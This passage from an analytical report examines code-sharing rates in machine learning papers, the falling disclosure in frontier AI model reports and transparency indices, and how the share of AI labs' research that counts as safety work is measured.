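A better test would follow the same company teams over time and compare the topics they publish on. If papers close to the company's products disappeared while the rest included code as often as before, selection would be the likely cause. If papers on every topic became more likely to include code, the researchers' habits would probably have changed.

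### What counts as releasing code

The measured rate of code release depends heavily on where researchers look for code and what they count as a release. The figures below are all for 2024 papers. The first five rows cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and the last covers the experimental papers at all five main conferences.

| What the researchers counted | Source | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the code-hosting site GitHub in the abstract | *Paper2Code* | 19.5% |
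| A probable link to code anywhere in the paper | Hicsonmez and colleagues | 84% |
| A link that leads to files one can download | Hicsonmez and colleagues | 62% |
| Files that include code for training or testing the model | Hicsonmez and colleagues | 49% |
| Files that include the trained model's weights | Hicsonmez and colleagues | 20% |
| A statement in the text that code is available | Coakley and colleagues | 69% |

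Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) needed only a quick estimate of code sharing for *Paper2Code*, a study about generating code automatically, so they looked for links in abstracts. Most authors put the link later in the paper, so this method missed more than half of the code. A reader could therefore draw opposite conclusions about how common code sharing is from that figure and the 69%.

Hicsonmez and colleagues went further than most, using software to try to download every set of code it found in papers from 2021 to 2025. Many of the links failed, but some of those counted as failures were live links to somebody else's tool, which the software had mistaken for the paper's own code. Other downloads worked but contained only a short description. They note that pages still promising "code coming soon" a year or more after the conference are easy to find.

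Coakley and colleagues did not count promises to release code later, but they did not open any links. They also counted code in a paper's supplementary files, which a search for online repositories would miss, and excluded theoretical papers, which often have no code to release. These last two choices each explain part of the gap between 69% and 49%.

Figures based on authors' own reports are higher still. Pineau and colleagues reported that, among NeurIPS 2019 submissions whose authors said they had provided code, reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5%. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) found that 45.9% of language-processing submissions reported a link to code. They estimated that the true rate among accepted papers might be 32.8% after allowing for false reports.

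A company may release working code for running its model but not for training it, which Hicsonmez and colleagues describe as a commonly accepted compromise. Outsiders can then check the model's test results, but not what data it learned from or whether the training worked as described. Authors also leave out small tricks that raise scores on competitive tests, so others can repeat some of a paper's results but not the best ones.

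Other code is complete but unusable without something that only the company has. One researcher told Collberg and Proebsting that a system could not be made public because it ran on top of a commercial product. The equivalent in AI is a program that sends questions to a company's internal model. The company can release all of that program and get a yes on a code checklist, even though nobody outside can run it. Universities have the same problem when their experiments depend on a model that a company later changes or withdraws.

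Cost can also make results hard to reproduce, because few outsiders can afford to repeat the training of a very large model. But Pineau and colleagues point out that other teams reproduced DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo and Google's language model BERT within months of their release.

A good description can partly make up for missing code. Edward Raff tried to reproduce the methods of 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. Pineau and colleagues add that his success rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to help, but the difference is large enough to suggest that papers often leave out details the authors know. A company that publishes no code but answers questions may therefore be more useful to outsiders than one that posts code it no longer maintains.

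### The uncertain fall in 2025

The long rise in code sharing may have ended. Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences they studied (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences), but their own yearly counts show a smaller change than that description suggests. The table gives the share of papers with code for either training or testing.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
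|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| ICML | 31% | 40% | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 38% | 46% | 51% | 49% |

This measure did not decline at ICLR or ICML, although the share of papers with training code fell by one to three percentage points at each.

The 2025 figure for NeurIPS papers with either training or test code may be a misprint. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with training code fell from 47% to 36% and the share with test code fell from 47% to 39%, yet the share with at least one of them barely changed. In the previous four years, the number of papers with at least one was 4% to 8% higher than the number with whichever type was more common. In 2025 it was 25% higher. At the usual ratio, the combined share for 2025 would be about 42%, which would match the marked decline they describe.

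This fall could come from the method. The software found 684 NeurIPS papers with no web address in 2023, but only 2 in 2024 and 34 in 2025. This sudden change suggests that nearly every paper had begun to include standard text containing links. The number of links that failed to open then more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The software may have been picking the wrong address in papers that did have code.

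On a cautious reading of the study, code sharing levelled off at ICLR and ICML and may have fallen at NeurIPS. The study does not separate companies from universities, so it cannot show how much each contributed to any decline.

### The closure of Papers with Code

In the same year, it became harder to check whether the fall was real. Papers with Code, a free website owned by Meta, linked papers to their code and to tables of the best results on standard tests. According to Coursera, it shut down in July 2025, although its past data are still available. CodeSOTA, a website that hopes to replace it, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July in its *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* and says that the service that let other programs request the site's data also closed.

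Researchers can still use the archive to study earlier years. For papers published after the closure, they have to find the links themselves, as Hicsonmez and colleagues did. If a chart combines the two kinds of data, any rise or fall in the middle of 2025 could come from the change in method. Conferences late that year, such as NeurIPS, fall entirely after the change.

Replacements are on the way. A Hugging Face engineer who introduced himself as Niels wrote in an online discussion that he was reviving the site with AI agents that read papers in bulk, and that he was checking their results himself for now. An index built this way may be more complete than the old one, which would make code sharing seem to grow even if only the coverage had improved.

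### No release rates for the leading labs

No one seems to have published code release rates for individual labs. Coakley and colleagues do not break down their results by institution, and they leave a finer breakdown by type of institution to future work. Their company group covers all firms, from Google to small start-ups, and most of its papers probably have university authors too. Of the 69 company papers among the 400 papers labelled by hand, only 11 came entirely from companies.

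The averages could easily hide opposite trends. If hundreds of smaller companies started sharing code to attract attention while a few leading labs stopped, the company rate would still rise.

The public dataset allows a partial answer, because it includes the passages on which the language model based its answers. Someone could calculate a yearly rate for papers by Google and Meta. With 100 papers, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, small enough to detect a large change. The exercise would be almost useless for OpenAI or Anthropic, because the margin would be about 24 points even if all of the 17 or so papers that such a lab publishes in an average year appeared at these conferences. Reading their papers one by one would be more informative, but it would still leave out the labs' strongest models, which the companies usually describe in model reports.

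## Do the reports on the labs' strongest models disclose less than before?

OpenAI and Google have disclosed much less about how they build their strongest models since 2023, and Meta has disclosed less since 2025. Anthropic, which released its first Claude model in 2023, publishes hardly any of these details. However, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose a fair amount about their models' risks, and Meta, several Chinese companies and, in 2025, OpenAI have released models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can test a model much more easily when they have its weights, but they learn little about how the company trained it.

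### Why conference papers can't answer the question

The growth of code sharing at the main conferences is weak evidence of how openly the labs report on their strongest models, because companies now rarely present those models there. OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS in 2020 but published its GPT-4 report only online, so a study of conference papers would not cover it.

Including the missing reports would barely change the averages, because ten model reports added to the 12,026 papers from the 2024 conferences would make up less than 0.1% of the total. The reports should be measured separately because they describe the models that most people use and many other researchers study.

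### Nine models compared

The table asks the same seven questions about nine models. To get a "yes", a company had to disclose:

- the number of parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights;
- the architecture, meaning the number of layers and their dimensions;
- the amount of training data and its main sources;
- the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run;
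- the type and number of chips;
- the code that trained the model;
- the weights themselves, for anyone to download.

"Partly" means that the company gave only a general description or some of the details.

| | Parameters | Architecture | Data | Compute | Hardware | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
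| PaLM (Google, 2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google, 2025) | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
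| Claude 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |

The 2025 rows rely mainly on Wan and colleagues, who checked companies' websites and other documents as well as the model reports. A "no" in those rows is therefore stronger evidence of nondisclosure than an omission from a single report.

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), shows how much OpenAI once disclosed. It gives the model 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide. In this design, a layer contains about 12 × width² parameters, so a reader can check the advertised size of 175 billion:

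12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion

The paper also lists the training data by source. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the text the model processed in training. The rest came from pages linked from elsewhere online, Wikipedia and two collections of books. Even then, OpenAI identified the book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2", and it named the type of chip but not the number.

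OpenAI's report on GPT-4 is 100 pages long but gives neither the model's size nor the amount of training data. It identifies GPT-4 only as a Transformer, the standard design for language models. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture. Using a chart and earlier research on how models improve with size, it estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 20 times the largest dataset anyone had reported before. Outsiders had no good way to check this estimate without OpenAI's figures.

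Google became less open at about the same time. It described PaLM in detail in April 2022, but in May 2023 it withheld the size of its successor, PaLM 2. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), which tested both models, gives PaLM's number of parameters and the types of source its 780 billion tokens of training data came from, and reports that it was trained on two groups of 3,072 chips each. For PaLM 2, it mentions only the general training method and better reasoning and language skills.

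Meta kept publishing these details for longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the largest model has 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, and also gives its training compute. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey later updated to cover newer models, lists 15 trillion training tokens and 16,000 chips for the same model. But Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, its main model of 2025, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an announcement from Stanford University's AI institute.

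The items therefore disappeared at different times. OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its strongest models after GPT-2, three years before it stopped disclosing their size. None of the nine releases included training code, so its disclosure could not decline. Anthropic's row can't show whether the company became less open, because it had no public model before 2023 to compare with Claude 4.

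### What outsiders can work out from the numbers

Each missing number matters more than it might seem, because researchers use the published figures to calculate the others. For most language models, a simple formula connects three of them:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to adjust the model afterwards. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data in many languages, uses the formula to estimate compute for models whose developers disclose the parameter and token counts. For a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the estimate is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

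The formula also works in reverse. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Dividing that by six times the number of parameters gives 299 billion tokens, close to the 300 billion that OpenAI reported. So if a company publishes any two of compute, parameters and tokens, readers can calculate the third. Google gave Wan and colleagues a similar reason for withholding its compute figures, writing that compute and parameters together "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach".

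A parameter count can mislead readers if the company doesn't also describe the architecture. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. Trinity Large, one such model in *UberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Anyone who put the larger number into the formula would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 31.

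Readers can also estimate compute from chip hours. Meta reported using 7.38 million H100 chip hours to train Llama 4, compared with 30.84 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. If the chips did as much work per hour in both cases, Llama 4 took roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter as many as the older model. Meta therefore disclosed enough for a rough estimate, although Wan and colleagues gave it no point for compute. OpenAI and Anthropic provide no comparable figures for o3 and Claude 4.

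### What the AI Index found

The nine models in the table are too few to show what is normal, and none dates from the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, covers many more models. It uses a list of "notable" models compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Epoch AI chooses models for reasons such as record-breaking performance, historical importance or many citations.

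The report found that the developers of several of the most resource-intensive models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. It concludes that frontier labs' reporting of parameter counts "has stopped".

This makes some of the report's own charts hard to interpret. The largest reported models have had around a trillion parameters for three years, but a chart of reported sizes leaves out every model whose developer keeps the size secret. Stanford HAI warns that the flat line probably understates the real growth.

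Epoch AI's chart of training compute keeps rising because Epoch estimates the figures that companies don't report. When it can, it bases these estimates on chip data or on the size of the model and dataset. If a company has published neither, Epoch compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is the least reliable method, since better training techniques can raise a model's scores without extra compute. The chart depends more on such guesses when companies disclose less.

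Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 and made it open source for 4. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had it withheld. Among experimental papers at the main conferences, however, 69% pointed to public code in 2024. The two measures differ, since a conference paper can count as sharing code without including everything needed to train a model. Still, a gap this large suggests that code sharing in ordinary research has had little influence on how developers release major models.

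Some of the change since 2020 may come from companies' growing share of notable models, which reached 87 of 95 in 2025. If companies had always released less code than universities, this growth would have lowered the overall rate even if no company had changed its practice. But it can't explain how low the rate is now. Companies withheld training code for at least 72 of their 87 models (83%), a minimum that assumes all eight models from other developers also came without it.

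The exact counts will change as Epoch AI adds models to its list. The full report gives 50 notable American models for 2025, while the online summary, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks about many more kinds of information. Its authors award one point for each of 100 items, called indicators, that a company discloses about its main model:

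- 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, compute, training methods and cost.
- 30 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and release.
- 36 cover its use, from the number of users to the rules they must follow.

For the 2025 edition, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote reports on their own disclosures. Wan and colleagues prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, with the help of an AI agent that searched public documents. Two people then scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

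The score partly measures how much effort a company puts into the index. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Some of that gap probably exists because secretive companies were less willing to take part. But companies that wrote reports could also reveal things they had never published, such as how they organise their teams.

The scoring also weights every item equally, so a point for an organisation chart counts as much as one for training compute. A company could stop disclosing its data and still keep its score by publishing better rules for its users.

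### How much of the fall in the index is real?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two averages cover different companies. Five of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition were missing in 2025, and four new ones joined: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The newcomers averaged only 21.5. Working from the published scores, one can separate the effect of these changes from the rest:

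| | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine companies scored in both years, in 2024 | about 55 |
| The same nine companies in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

The scores of the nine companies included in both years fell by only five or six points on average. The other two-thirds of the overall fall came from the change in which companies were scored.

But an average over nine companies hides what happened at the leading labs. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The leading labs all lost points:

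| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Average of the four | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

The four companies' scores fell by an average of 13.5 points between 2024 and 2025, more than twice the average drop for the group of nine. Between 2023 and 2025, however, Google's score barely changed and Anthropic's rose by ten points.

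The indicators changed as well. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* had announced in 2023 that later editions would revise them. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, only 9 are unchanged, 36 are revised and 55 are new. Many became stricter. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". Now it has to list the specific abilities it trained the model to have. Others became easier. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them.

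Scoring the 2024 disclosures with the 2025 indicators would show how much the new criteria lowered the scores, but nobody seems to have done this. IBM's and Writer's scores rose, so companies could still improve, but the new questions may have been harder than the old ones. The losses of five points at Anthropic and six at Google are small enough that the revision alone could explain them. Anthropic also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered its score.

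Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years, so the reporting method doesn't explain their larger losses. The best evidence that some of the decline is real comes from cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: who supplies its computing power | Microsoft Azure | Not disclosed |
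| Meta: training hardware | 16,000 A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
| AI21 Labs: amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
| AI21 Labs: training compute | 6 × 10²³ operations | Not disclosed |

Some of these losses matter more than others. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft was widely known, but outsiders can't easily replace a missing figure for data or compute. Wan and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such losses were. Counting the losses across the nine unchanged indicators at all nine companies would take only 81 comparisons and would be more convincing than the change in the average.

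Mistral, a French company, lost 37 points, the most of any company. Its main model was open-weight in 2024 and closed in 2025, which is a real change. But Wan and colleagues also had to prepare Mistral's 2025 report themselves, so the size of the fall is less certain.

Companies also became less willing to take part. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. In 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted but did not score ten companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia.

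### More about risks than about training

Whether a report looks open depends on what the reader wants to know. The table shows how many points Wan and colleagues gave five companies' models in six areas.

| Points earned | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company obtained its data (of 12) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| What the data contains (of 5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
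| Compute (of 9) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Basic facts about the model (of 4) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Risks (of 5) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards (of 5) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

OpenAI earned 1 of the 30 points for data, compute and basic facts about o3, but 7 of the 10 for risks and safeguards. Anthropic's scores for Claude 4 were similar. Meta and DeepSeek did the opposite, each earning ten points in the first four areas and one or two in the last two. Google scored low in both groups.

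The argument that model reports have changed their subject rather than become less informative is fair for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for the leading labs in general. Only four of the 13 companies in the index released their model with results from risk tests done before release, and Google and Meta were not among them. Google also published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments.

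Information about risks is probably more useful than a parameter count to someone deciding whether to use a model. But information about risks doesn't help a researcher who wants to know why the model behaves as it does, or whether a different training method would have made it safer.

The published test results are also hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM did so for tests of risks.

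Companies disclose less than they used to about how far their training data overlaps with these tests. This overlap is an important source of error, because a model that saw the questions in training can score well from memory. The GPT-3 paper reported that OpenAI had tried to remove overlapping text, that a bug had left some of it in, and that the company could not afford to train the model again. The paper estimated how much the remaining overlap affected the results. In 2025 none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap. A model report can therefore contain many more test results than the GPT-3 paper but give readers less reason to trust them.

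### What open weights let outsiders check

Releasing a model's weights is the strongest evidence that a company has remained open. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta released the weights of their main models in 2025. That August, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2.

Outsiders can do things with a model's weights that no report would allow. For example, *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) examines how best to divide Llama 3.1 among several chips. It uses that model partly because researchers have full access to it for repeatable experiments. The experiments required the exact number of layers and their dimensions, which outsiders can read directly from the files. Researchers with the weights can also examine what happens inside a model and run the same version again years later, after the company has replaced it.

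But the weights are the result of training, not a record of it.

| Question | Can outsiders answer it with the weights? |
|---|---|
| How large is the model, and how are its layers arranged? | Yes |
| Does it achieve the reported test scores? | Usually, if the company also gives its prompts and settings |
| Did the training data include a particular text? | Sometimes: a model that can recite a long passage has almost certainly seen it, but failing to recite it proves nothing |
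| What was the training data as a whole? | No |
| How much compute did the training take? | Only with further information, such as the number of training tokens |
| What did the company try and abandon? | No |
| What risks did the company find before release? | No, although outsiders can run their own tests |

In the 2025 index, the five companies whose main models have open weights averaged 50 points and the eight with closed models averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the open group's lead. The median score was 32 for the open group and 37 for the closed group, so a typical company with open weights scored slightly lower.

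Much of what these companies disclose about the model itself would have been hard to keep secret anyway. All five received points for disclosing the model's basic properties and describing its architecture in detail, but anyone with the weights can find the number of parameters and the layout of the layers. Sharing the training code is a better test of how willing a company is to go further, and IBM was the only one of the five to do so.

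OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models, so outsiders can study them closely, but it kept the weights of its strongest models private. Experiments on gpt-oss may suggest how OpenAI's other models work, but they can't reveal the size, data or training of o3.

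## Did safety papers follow the same trend as capabilities papers?

In its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018 according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected these concerns to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

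In *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Anthropic wrote of its capabilities research, "We generally don't publish this kind of work." It explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

If OpenAI's prediction was right, its capabilities papers should have become rarer relative to its safety papers. Anthropic described a standing policy, so its capabilities papers should have been rare from the start. Neither company promised to publish more safety papers than before.

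Safety papers probably did not follow the same trend as capabilities papers. The number of company papers on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and testing rose quickly up to early 2025, while the companies' total output may have fallen. Across ten leading conferences, the number of safety papers rose nearly fortyfold in five years. But nobody seems to have published a reliable yearly count of both kinds of paper for each lab, and the only analysis that tracks the labs separately found that safety's share had fallen at Anthropic.

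### What counts as a safety paper

Delaney and colleagues counted only technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks through misuse or accidents. They excluded policy research, fixes for systems already in use, and ways of making society more resilient, such as using AI to improve cybersecurity. They found 80 such papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and put each in a single category after reading its title and abstract.

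| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Human feedback: better ways of using people's judgements to train models | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour | 19 |
| Robustness: preventing failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Five smaller categories | 11 |

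Strauss and colleagues defined safety research much more broadly. They counted any research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes AI more reliable, before or after a product's release. Their eight categories are testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, the safety of AI agents, interpretability, policy and governance, and privacy and security.

They searched the titles and abstracts of their 9,439 generative AI papers for words such as "control", "evaluation" and "benchmarking", which cut the set by about half. They then used a language model to classify the remaining papers, and it labelled 1,178 as safety research. Their testing category includes performance benchmarks as well as tests for risks, so a paper that presents a new benchmark can count as safety research, although developers also use benchmarks to make their models more capable.

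Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined papers from ten conferences and made safety and ethics separate classes. Safety, for them, means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Discrimination and loss of privacy mostly belong to ethics. The same paper can therefore fall into different groups in different studies:

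| Subject of the paper | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Safety | Safety | Probably safety |
| Social bias in a language model | Left out | Safety | Usually ethics |
| Protecting personal data | Left out | Safety | Usually ethics |
| AI policy | Left out | Safety | Safety or ethics, depending on the risk |

Some reviews define AI safety even more broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) included fairness, privacy and explainability in its count of papers up to 2019. It found rapid growth from 2015 onwards, but the journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*,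 and common keywords included "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems". Few people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI would consider much of this work part of their field.

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers but didn't count the labs' other papers, so their total can't be used to work out what share of the labs' research was about safety. The total is also sensitive to the search method. It rose 31%, from 61 in an earlier version, when they fixed the fault in their code.

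When Delaney and colleagues presented the work on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, a commenter pointed out that their data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research from the period. They replied that most of the missing papers had none of their search terms in the title and no link on the company's website. They had also let each company decide what counted as a paper, so their data included some of Anthropic's "Circuits Updates". This kind of count favours a lab that lists more of its work on its own website.

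### The dispute over human feedback

The largest category in that count, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is also the most disputed. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Researchers first developed the method to make AI safer, but it also turned models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which made them much easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

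Anthropic addressed the dispute directly in 2023 and concluded that RLHF was safety research. It argued that:

- later safety methods built on RLHF, including Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles;
- the method makes models more honest, and so more useful as assistants in safety research;
- companies may invest more in safety if they see that it also makes their models more valuable.

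Counting research as safety because a safety method later depended on it would make the category too broad. It would include the work of making models larger, which is the clearest example of capabilities research, because Anthropic wrote in the same post that Constitutional AI works only on large models. A better reason for including RLHF is its purpose, since the people who developed it wanted to control what models do. But purpose is hard to judge from an abstract, especially once a method has become a standard part of building a product.

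Removing all the human feedback papers would reduce Delaney and colleagues' total from 80 to 49. The dispute could reduce the total by at most that much, because the category also includes methods with little commercial use so far, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right.

The choice can also create or remove a trend. Suppose a lab publishes 100 papers a year and moves ten researchers' worth of work from robotics to human feedback:

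| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that everyone calls safety | 10 | 10 |
| Papers on human feedback | 2 | 12 |
| All other papers | 88 | 78 |
| Safety share if human feedback counts as safety | 12% | 22% |
| Safety share if it counts as capabilities | 10% | 10% |

Depending on whether they counted papers on human feedback as safety research, one reader would report that the lab's share of safety papers had nearly doubled, and another that it hadn't changed. This problem is greatest after 2020, when human feedback went from an experimental method to a normal step in training chatbots.

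Anthropic's own research categories are finer than safety and capabilities. It uses the term "alignment capabilities" for methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF, and "alignment science" for work that checks whether such methods succeed, including interpretability. If researchers published separate figures for these two types, readers could decide which to count as safety research.

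### Safety's share of company and university papers

Strauss and colleagues also counted papers that weren't about safety, so we can calculate safety's share from their data. With credit for joint papers divided among the institutions, safety papers made up 16.7% of the five companies' generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, compared with 12.2% at the six universities.

Their tables make it easy to get this wrong. Two of them have a row labelled "All Generative AI", but the figures in it leave out the safety papers. The total of 9,439 papers that they give elsewhere is correct only if the two rows are added together. Anyone who divides one row by the other will overstate the share:

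| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 255 | 438 |
| Row labelled "All Generative AI" | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| True total | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety as a share of the true total | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| Safety divided by the "All Generative AI" row | 20.0% | 13.9% |

With full counting, the shares are 15.1% and 11.5%. The companies' share is higher with either counting method, and with thousands of papers the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

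However, Anthropic alone could account for most of the companies' lead over the universities. If all 62 of its papers (under fractional counting) were about safety, the other four companies would have 193 safety papers out of 1,465, or 13.2%, one point above the universities. Their true share is probably somewhat higher, since not everything Anthropic publishes is about safety. Companies in general may therefore be only slightly more focused on safety than universities.

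The companies' safety research also concentrates on certain topics. Strauss and colleagues found that most of it was on alignment and testing, while work on ethics and bias had faded and now came almost entirely from universities. A separate keyword search found 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation, and 9 and 53 on medical settings, although the universities published only 2.3 times as many papers overall.

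Even if company safety research grew as a whole, parts of it may have shrunk. The companies may have published less on whether chatbots discriminate or mislead patients, and more on whether models follow their developers' intentions.

### More safety papers or fewer capabilities papers?

A rising share of safety papers fits OpenAI's prediction, but the share can rise in several ways. Consider an example with three hypothetical labs, each of which starts out publishing 20 safety papers and 80 capabilities papers a year.

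| | Safety papers | Capabilities papers | Safety share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs at the start | 20 | 80 | 20% | 100 |
| Lab A later | 40 | 80 | 33% | 120 |
| Lab B later | 20 | 40 | 33% | 60 |
| Lab C later | 15 | 30 | 33% | 45 |

Labs A, B and C could all report the same increase in the share of their papers devoted to safety, though their publishing has changed in different ways. Lab A has doubled its safety output and publishes as much capabilities research as before. Lab B publishes no more safety research than before and has halved its capabilities papers, much as expected in the Charter. Lab C publishes less of both, and its safety output has fallen by a quarter.

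Telling these cases apart requires yearly counts of each kind of paper. Strauss and colleagues show yearly safety papers for the five companies combined, but only in a chart. They describe a "notable acceleration" in alignment and testing, while policy work and research on risks after release stayed low throughout. Google DeepMind's total output of generative AI papers probably fell in 2024.

These findings suggest that safety papers became a larger share of the companies' output because the companies published more on alignment and testing and probably less on other subjects. This would place them between Lab A and Lab B.

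The gaps in the database for 2024 distort shares less than counts, because both safety and capabilities papers are missing. Some distortion remains because the research that Strauss and colleagues took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites wasn't affected by the database's delay.

Suppose the companies publish 440 papers a year. The study finds 400 of them through the database, including 40 about safety, and the other 40 through the websites, including 30 about safety. The true safety share is 70 out of 440, or 15.9%. If the database has only three-quarters of its papers for the latest year, the study will find 60 safety papers out of 340, or 17.6%. The delay would create a false rise of 1.7 percentage points, which could explain a slight increase but not a large one.

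A bigger problem is that the growth was in alignment and testing, the two categories closest to capabilities research. Alignment includes work that makes models "functional, helpful, and harmless", and testing includes benchmarks of ordinary performance. The companies needed more of both as they turned their models into products. Another study might call some of the new safety papers product research.

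### Separate trends at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, posted on fi-le.net on 8 January 2026, is the only analysis to follow the labs separately over time. It uses 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's online list, which begins in 2023.

The author gave each title to a language model, Gemini Flash 3, and asked how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. A title counted as safety if the model gave safety a probability of about half or more. The author then fitted a smooth curve to each lab's results to estimate how the share of safety titles changed over time.

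| | What the analysis covers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts, 2016 to 2025 | Rising |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers, 2023 to 2025 | Rising slightly |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts, 2021 to 2025 | Falling clearly |

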